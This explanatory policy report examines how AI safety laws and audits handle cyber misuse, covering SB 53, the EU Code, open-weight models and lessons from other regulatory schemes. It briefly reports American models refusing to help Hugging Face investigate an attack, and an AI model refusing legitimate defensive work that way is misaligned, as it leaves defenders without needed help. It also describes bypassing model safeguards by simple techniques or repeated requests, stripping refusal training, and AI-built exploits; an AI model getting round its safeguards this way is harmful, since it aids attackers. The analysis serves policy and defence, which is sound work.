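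The California dispute began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own safety framework. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI had classed the model as high risk for cybersecurity under that framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model behaving deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

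OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The attorney general's office, the only body that can sue under the law, declined to say whether it was investigating.

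Both sides accepted that OpenAI had found a serious cyber capability, but they disagreed about what the finding required the company to do. The answer depended on a sentence that OpenAI had written. A company benefits when it writes its own obligations vaguely, and it can later revise them if it publishes a justification. The law would work better against misuse if each framework named the test result that triggers a safeguard and the deadline for putting it in place. An outsider could then check compliance without guessing what the company meant.

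### The case for outside audit

If regulators lack the staff to check companies' claims, independent auditors could do it. Brundage and colleagues propose that these auditors use non-public information to verify what the leading developers say about safety and security. They argue that publishing more documents cannot replace these audits, because many important details are properly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors solve a similar problem by examining a company's private accounts and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

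Outside evaluators already test some models before release, but they usually study one model, under a contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what they publish. Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would cover four types of risk, including intentional misuse.

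The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess the whole organisation. The third and fourth aim for much greater certainty, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

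The difference matters for a condition such as late detection. If a company claims that it usually catches criminal use within a day, an auditor at the first level might read its summary and find it consistent. An auditor at the second level could interview investigators, compare a sample of closed accounts with the dates of their first suspicious requests, and ask why a stolen key had worked for three weeks. That would give a regulator information that no system card currently contains. The auditor still could not discover attacks that the company had never noticed.

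Besides paying for an audit, a company must have staff prepare records and answer questions, perhaps just before a launch. Audits also add a security risk, because a spy could recruit or hack any outsider with access to a model's internals. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality. Finding enough experts may be harder, because auditors would need many of the same specialists that the AI Office is struggling to hire. Rapid growth in private auditing could leave the regulator with even fewer.

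When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor also has a conflict of interest, because an auditor that reports problems may lose the contract to a more lenient competitor. The proposal would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise their terms so that companies could not shop around for a favourable verdict, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A non-profit body would oversee auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors in the United States.

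Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business if audits became common. This is a reason to want evidence on whether audits change companies' behaviour, but the proposal relies mainly on comparisons with other industries. The contributors' interests do not make the argument wrong, and people who have tested models know best where current access falls short.

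The United States is about to try a version of the idea. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and the companies signed in September. The signatories include Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code.

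Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards those auditors may have to apply. Early audits could check only whether each company follows its own rules, which would have done little to settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could do more if its contract let it judge whether the rules were adequate and report a serious danger directly to the government.

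## Changes after release, and models the duties do not reach

Even a thorough audit describes a model only at one moment. Developers keep training their models, and users keep finding new uses for them. The Code of Practice contains several duties meant to catch such changes, but they work only if the law can reach the provider and the provider still controls the model.

### Why an assessment goes out of date

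New software can make an old model more dangerous, as ARTEX did. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, warns that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk" because the model's tools and the software directing it add to what it can do.

Further training can have a similar effect. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour and skills. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new version was more than twice as good at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A test of GLM-5.2 would therefore have been a poor guide to what GLM-5.3 could do.

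A model may also achieve more when it runs for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by how many hours a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours. When the researchers repeated its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, but attackers can also pay for repeat attempts.

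New users change the risk even if the model and its tools stay the same. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders. An assessment that found that limited release acceptable would not justify selling the model to everyone.

### Keeping the assessment current

Measure 3.5 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to monitor a model from its release until they withdraw it from the market. Suggested methods include paying people who report flaws, recording breaches of the terms of use, and watching public forums, known malware and code-sharing sites. A company that watched code-sharing sites would probably have noticed ARTEX in July. Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe.

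The results of monitoring can set off other duties, each with its own deadline.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests (Measure 1.2) | Points the signatory chose beforehand, such as a date or an amount of computation | At those points |
| Model Report update (Measure 7.6) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined | A "reasonable amount of time"; before release if the signatory changes the model |
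| Regular Model Report update (Measure 7.6) | The model is among the signatory's most capable on the market | Every six months, with exceptions |
| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | Reasonable grounds to doubt the Framework or compliance with it | At least every 12 months after a model's release |
| Incident report (Measure 9.3) | The signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

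The examples of grounds for an update in Measure 7.6 cover all four kinds of change. They include further training, additional tools, more computing time and a material change in how people use the model. Other grounds are a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a competitor's similar model, and any development that makes earlier tests a poor guide to the real world. The release of ARTEX arguably met several of these conditions.

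The weakness is in the timing. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change. But if the danger comes from somebody else's software, the signatory decides whether its case is "materially" undermined and has no fixed number of days to respond, even though attackers were misusing ARTEX within weeks. Once the signatory approves an update, it has five business days to send the update to the AI Office.

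The six-month rule is a backstop, but it covers only a company's most capable models, so it could miss the mid-range ones that some criminals use. It also does not apply if the model has not changed, although new tools should count as a change. Even where the rule applies, a report filed in early June would not be due for renewal until early December, about six weeks after hackers disrupted the European Commission's payroll.

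The yearly Framework assessment covers whether a signatory's procedures suit the way people will probably use its models over the next 12 months, and whether the signatory has followed them. Incident reporting is much faster, but it starts only after the signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. The signatory must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

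Other laws have similar rules. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release, once those duties start to apply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish a new transparency report when they release a substantially modified model.

### Responsibility for modified models

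For high-risk systems, the provider's duties pass to any company that substantially modifies the system, sells it under its own name or gives it a new high-risk purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model counts as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations.

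The rule exempts thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, but computation is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the computation used to train it, so a firm could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and sell the result while staying well below the threshold. Someone who removes the safeguards for private use places nothing on the market and so does not become a provider at all.

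Under Measure 5.1 of the Code, the original developer's safeguards must be robust enough to withstand attempts to remove them by retraining, taking into account how the company distributes the model. A signatory that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, must therefore plan for people who will alter it.

### Models with public weights

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after it published the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options for copies that run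 on other people's machines. The main safeguard left is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often reverse easily.

Attackers may not need to alter the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers found similar results with other open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI simply repeated the request a few times.

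The assessment before publication is therefore the most important one under the Code, because it is the company's last chance to hold the model back. If a model would give criminals dangerous hacking skills and its only protection is a tendency to refuse, a signatory would struggle to justify publishing it. The Code suggests releasing such a model in stages and withholding the weights at first. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Partners can find some problems in two weeks, but that leaves little time to fix them before the weights are published.

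The duties that follow publication are weak. Security duties end when the weights become public, since nobody needs to steal them. The company must still monitor the model until it withdraws it from the market, but it can't see what people do on private machines. If it takes down the download page, its duty to monitor may end while copies continue to circulate, as copies of ARTEX did after GitHub removed it.

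Open models also affect the duties on closed ones. The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if the public can download a more capable one. This is reasonable with respect to theft, because a thief would gain little. But open models are improving quickly, so companies could soon be allowed to stop protecting models that were at the frontier less than a year earlier.

### Stolen and resold access

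A criminal with a stolen API key still uses the developer's servers, so the developer's safeguards and monitoring still work, but its check on the customer's identity fails. The developer can cancel the key, but it can't cut off someone running a downloaded copy of the model. The key ShinyHunters affiliates used kept working for weeks.

Resale causes a similar problem. A reseller can open an account that looks legitimate and pass requests from many buyers through it. The developer sees one busy customer and may not know who the buyers are. If it closes the account, the buyers can move to another reseller. A useful risk assessment would measure how long resale takes to detect, but the Code's security duties concern the model and the company's infrastructure. Customers are responsible for keeping their own keys safe. A customer whose agent is not high-risk has no duty under the AI Act to protect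 its keys, although other laws on data protection and cybersecurity may apply.

Access can also help a competitor copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, keeping the weights secret did not stop Moonshot from copying some of the models' abilities through ordinary use.

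### Providers that ignore the law, and personal use

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. An open-source licence does not exempt a model from the duties on systemic-risk models. The Commission can fine a provider and order it to withdraw the model, but a company with no sales, staff or property in Europe has much less to lose than one with European customers. Even if websites in the EU obeyed an order to remove the model, criminals could keep the copies they had or download it elsewhere.

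American rules also leave gaps. A company below SB 53's revenue threshold can publish a very capable model without taking on the law's heaviest duties. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The exemption for personal use removes the deployer's duties, but not those of the company that supplied the model. When someone uses a closed model at home, the provider can still monitor the account. If they run an open model on their own computer, nobody has to keep logs or monitor what the agent does.

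### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers estimate how far a new open model lags behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the networks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

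Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a smaller gap for general ability. *How far behind are open models?* finds a larger gap on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public tests.

| Source | Ability measured | Lag in months |
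|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Cyber | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 |

When the frontier is moving fast, a model only months behind it can be much less capable. In July, the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. In another test, the strongest closed models took full control of the target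 in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that closed models' main advantage is sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks.

Moonshot closed much of that gap within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5's release. Neither model completed the hardest network, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best. But Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

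How often criminals choose open models is much less certain. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that attackers used both cheap open models and resold access, but did not give the proportion of each. Anthropic's cases feature Claude because Anthropic cannot see attacks that run entirely on somebody else's model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals will prefer agents they can run privately. This is plausible, since no provider can close their accounts, but it is a prediction rather than evidence of what criminals have done so far.

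### What a delay can buy

If a company restricts a dangerous model and anyone can download an equally capable one five months later, the restriction can keep that capability from attackers for at most five months. The delay may be shorter if a competitor sells a similar model sooner or someone steals access.

The events of 2026 roughly follow this pattern:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to trusted defenders |
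| June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5; Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, which resembles closed models from November to February |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| September | Anthropic says models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's have arrived |
| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 in AISI's tests |

If GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview, the first restriction caused a delay of between four and five months. The delay may have been longer, because GLM-5.3 is somewhat further behind the frontier on Barry's index.

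Governments can impose restrictions too. In June, the US government made Anthropic take Mythos 5 offline over a way around its safeguards. About two weeks later, it allowed roughly 100 vetted American organisations to use the model again, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. SecureWorld argues that the release of GLM-5.2 undermined this strategy because the open model matched Mythos at finding bugs. Broader tests by AISI and CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with models from before Mythos Preview, which suggests that SecureWorld's conclusion was premature.

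An organisation benefits fully from a delay only if it can find and repair a weakness before the open model arrives. With a five-month delay, a software company that needs one month to find a flaw and one to distribute the repair has three months to spare. A water utility that finds the same flaw in a month but replaces its equipment only once a year could remain exposed for eight months after the delay ends. An organisation with a forgotten password gains almost nothing, because attackers could already exploit the password with older models.

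Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview in 2026 used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers find the flaw.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this danger on the web browser Firefox. They gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer, and succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

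Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which limits attackers' opportunity but does not remove it, since GLM-5.3 could produce an attack in less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready for users. A developer that did this would get more protection from the same five-month delay.

Supporters of restrictions reply, with good evidence, that delay and inconvenience still stop less skilled attackers, even if they don't stop a determined state. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment, and a similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack. Many criminals would give up or choose an easier crime. None of the attackers in Anthropic's September cases used a Mythos-class model, and an attacker who has to use a less reliable model will fail more often and may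 be noticed sooner.

This protection lasts only until somebody combines the open model with ready-made attack software such as ARTEX. Unskilled attackers don't need to buy expensive computers, because many companies rent access to open models. Ament and colleagues described their work as a security exercise, and none of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for them refused their requests. A restriction therefore delays unskilled attackers longer than skilled ones, but the extra time may be only weeks or months.

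Restrictions can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Giving vetted defenders early access addresses part of Delangue's objection, but in June the American list had room for only about 100 organisations.

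## How similar duties have performed elsewhere

The AI laws are too new for anyone to measure whether they reduce misuse, and some of their duties have not taken effect yet. But governments have long required companies in other industries to assess risks and write down how they will manage them, and researchers have measured the effects of some of those rules.

### What experts expect of AI risk assessment

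AI experts rate these duties highly. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, 70 to 86 percent agreed that assessment before release would be effective, compared with 70 to 91 percent for incident reporting and 62 to 87 percent for independent audits before release. The survey described demanding assessments, with tests for dangerous capabilities and attention to foreseeable misuse, so the result is more relevant to the Code of Practice than to Article 9.

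These figures measure opinion. The survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise them, so the results don't account for failures in any of these areas. Only 7.9 percent of the respondents, about six people, worked in industry. The researchers had also chosen the 27 measures partly because experts had already recommended them or because the measures had worked in related fields, so high scores across the list are unsurprising. Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence on whether the measures work.

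### Plans to prevent pollution

Some of that evidence comes from management-based regulation, meaning rules that require firms to plan and document how they manage a risk without prescribing the result. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) uses the example of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary version. Plant managers must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train staff and tell the surrounding community about the dangers, but the programme does not specify which safety equipment to install or how safe the plant has to be. The Code of Practice is similar because signatories must follow a set procedure but decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

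In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted similar rules for toxic chemicals, which required each plant to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared those subject to the rules with the rest. Plants under the rules cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less waste.

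This is good evidence that an order to plan can change what companies do, even when the law leaves the plan's contents to them. It has some weaknesses. The study measured total pounds of chemicals, so a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of something deadly. The states chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may also have been putting other pressure on polluters. Plants report their own releases to the federal inventory that supplied the data, so a plant could seem to improve by reporting fewer chemicals. Bennear examined that possibility and still concluded that the rules had a measurable positive effect.

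*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* studied the same question by comparing states that adopted pollution-prevention programmes at different times and with different designs. It also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. But it cautions that better monitoring by regulators may raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether they can verify the reports. A plant that expects an inspection may start reporting releases it used to leave out, which raises the official figures even if actual pollution hasn't changed.

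Figures on AI misuse have the same problem. A developer that improves its monitoring will find more criminals among its customers and may publish more cases. If a regulator treated a rise in published cases as a failure, developers would have a reason to monitor less carefully.

### The case for regulating AI this way

Coglianese, a legal scholar, and Crum, a computer scientist, argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that management-based regulation suits AI better than fixed rules do. Their "guardrails" are rules that specify a design or a result, while a "leash" gives a company flexibility as long as someone oversees the company.

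They argue that a regulator can write a standard test for car brakes because all brakes do the same job, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for any one test to cover. The regulator also knows less about the technology than the company does, and its knowledge goes out of date. Fixed rules can therefore miss their target. If a law forbids developers to use race as a variable, for instance, a model may still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban may also make it harder for developers to detect the discrimination.

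Coglianese and Crum suggest that a management-based rule might have prevented a death in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car hit a woman crossing a street at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on a phone. Such a rule would have required the company to describe what its system was for, identify how it could fail, test it, add safeguards and then repeat the process. A regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

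As evidence that the approach works, Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's study and a decline in foodborne illness after the United States introduced HACCP, a planning requirement under which food companies identify where contamination could occur and set up checks there. They concede that positive results are "never guaranteed". Regulators still have to decide which systems to cover, what the company must do and how closely people must supervise. Coglianese and Crum would also allow fixed rules for well-understood dangers.

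### New York City's audits of hiring software

Food and pollution rules cover companies that cannot easily deny making food or releasing chemicals. Under New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

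The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

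Five months after the law took effect, 155 students checked 391 employers as a job seeker would (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found that 18 employers (5 percent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 percent) had posted the notice to applicants, although many employers in the city were thought to use such tools.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if its software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Two employers with the same product can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law, has decided that the law does not apply to it, or uses no such software, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

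Employers also had a financial reason not to look for bias. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published audit that revealed discrimination could expose the employer to a much larger claim from applicants or federal regulators.

The audits that employers did publish were often weak. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. About one in six relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, so they can reveal nothing about how the software treats people. In some cases, the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator.

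Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated each group's impact ratio under the deliberately extreme assumption that all the unidentified applicants belonged to that group, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants resembled the identified ones, the figure was 28 percent.

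Some employers did publish unflattering results. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits, but the law did not require employers to act on this. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city department responsible for enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied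 on complaints to discover violations, but 75 percent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

The city has a similar weakness in overseeing its own technology. According to City & State (2026), a state audit published in August 2026 criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

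Nobody knows whether New York City's Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. One of its flaws is that a company can decide the law doesn't cover it without leaving a record for regulators to check. The EU's rules only partly avoid this flaw. Regulators can check the records of a provider that claims an exemption from the high-risk category, but a company that sells a general coding agent outside the listed uses leaves no such records.

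### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a written justification like the one the Code requires for releasing a model. This one took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe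 anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers by the judge who led the inquiry, describes what went wrong. The military had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part, and few people there knew that the safety case existed. Officials accepted it as complete at a slide presentation, although it had left 40 percent of the risks open or poorly addressed, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

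Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. The documents were long and hard to read, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and went unused once finished. Their writers set out to show that the equipment was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was sound. An earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard similar criticism of auditors for following paper trails without checking what staff did in practice.

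An inquiry into a single disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, because there are no inquiries into the ones that prevent accidents. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended making them shorter and writing them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. His inquiry also led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the British military's procurement body.

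At AI developers, the closest equivalent of the ground crew would be the investigators who close criminals' accounts. They know which lies customers tell and how long a stolen key usually works. A company could write its Model Report without asking them, and the report might describe the safeguards as their designers intended them to work.

### Thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific

Competent assessors can find real problems and still have little effect. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe 13 assessments that their organisation, Eticas, carried out with the German development agency GIZ between 2022 and 2026. The assessed systems included a landslide warning tool in Rwanda, a program that estimates coffee yields in Uganda and chatbots for farmers and entrepreneurs. The assessors examined documentation, code and data, and interviewed the developers.

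In every system, they found significant risks that the developers could fix. Most of the fixes were cheap because the projects were at an early stage. The Ugandan team, for instance, could anonymise farmers' records before releasing any data. The developers of a system that advises farmers in Kenya and India had worked hard to make its answers accurate, but they had no structured defence against hijacking through hostile instructions and no plan for responding to an AI incident.

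The developers cooperated willingly, but a team that adopted every recommendation got no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no better access to funding. Whether anything changed depended on each team's commitment and resources. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report on their own organisation's work, and they did not measure whether the systems harmed fewer people afterwards. The teams had also agreed to an assessment backed by their funder, so they were probably more cooperative than a company facing a duty it resents.

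An earlier Eticas audit had even less visible effect. It examined a Latin American government's model for identifying children at risk, which assessed 3.9 million children. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranked children by risk. But at the threshold officials used, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never published it, and Eticas does not know whether they acted on it.

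### Security controls that face real attackers

The Nimrod fire was an accident. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, is a closer comparison with misuse because it protects organisations against people who want to break in. It covers five groups of basic technical controls, such as installing security updates promptly. At the standard level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year. The scheme is voluntary, but some government contracts require it.

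The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims than others with the same cyber insurance policy. Insurance claims are a better measure than questionnaires because a claim normally means that something went wrong and cost money. The evaluation also cites a 2015 technical study by Such and colleagues in which the Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99 percent of the weaknesses that attackers could reach from the internet.

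Certification may not have caused the whole difference, since careful organisations may be more likely to apply. Most of the 606 current and former certificate holders surveyed for the evaluation thought they would have adopted the controls anyway. But 35 percent said they first got certified mainly because of a government contract, and those organisations did not necessarily care more about security than their competitors.

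The evaluation also surveyed 516 organisations that had never been certified, and they were about as confident in their security as the certificate holders. DSIT suspects overconfidence. A regulator would therefore learn little by asking companies whether they feel well protected.

An organisation can follow a respected management-based standard and still leave out simple protections. ISO 27001 is an international standard under which an organisation builds a system for managing its information security, with risk assessments and documented procedures. Of 53 organisations that held this certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42 percent said they met only some of the basic controls. The sample is small, the answers were self-reported, and some of the organisations may have had good alternatives to the controls they lacked.

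Even an effective scheme does little for a country if few organisations join it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of Britain's more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, or about 0.6 percent. Attacks were at record levels at the time. If certification really prevented 80 percent of successful attacks and certified organisations would otherwise have faced average risk, it would have reduced the national total by only about 0.5 percent (0.6 percent × 0.8).

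### Real and symbolic compliance

Critics of planning and audit duties warn of symbolic compliance, in which an organisation produces the policies and documents a law requires but otherwise carries on as before. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety". Gerchick and colleagues use "audit washing" for a related danger, in which an audit makes a product look trustworthy without good evidence. Management-based rules are especially vulnerable to symbolic compliance because a regulator can inspect a plan much more easily than a company's behaviour.

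Besides wasting money, this may lead managers to stop asking questions because they have an impressive document. Haddon-Cave believes that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" for this reason. This can happen without cynicism. Many of the people involved with the Nimrod sincerely believed it was safe, and a New York employer could comply fully with Local Law 144 by publishing an audit that revealed almost nothing.

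The table compares the schemes by the evidence for their results and by whether the source of the harm can change its behaviour in response.

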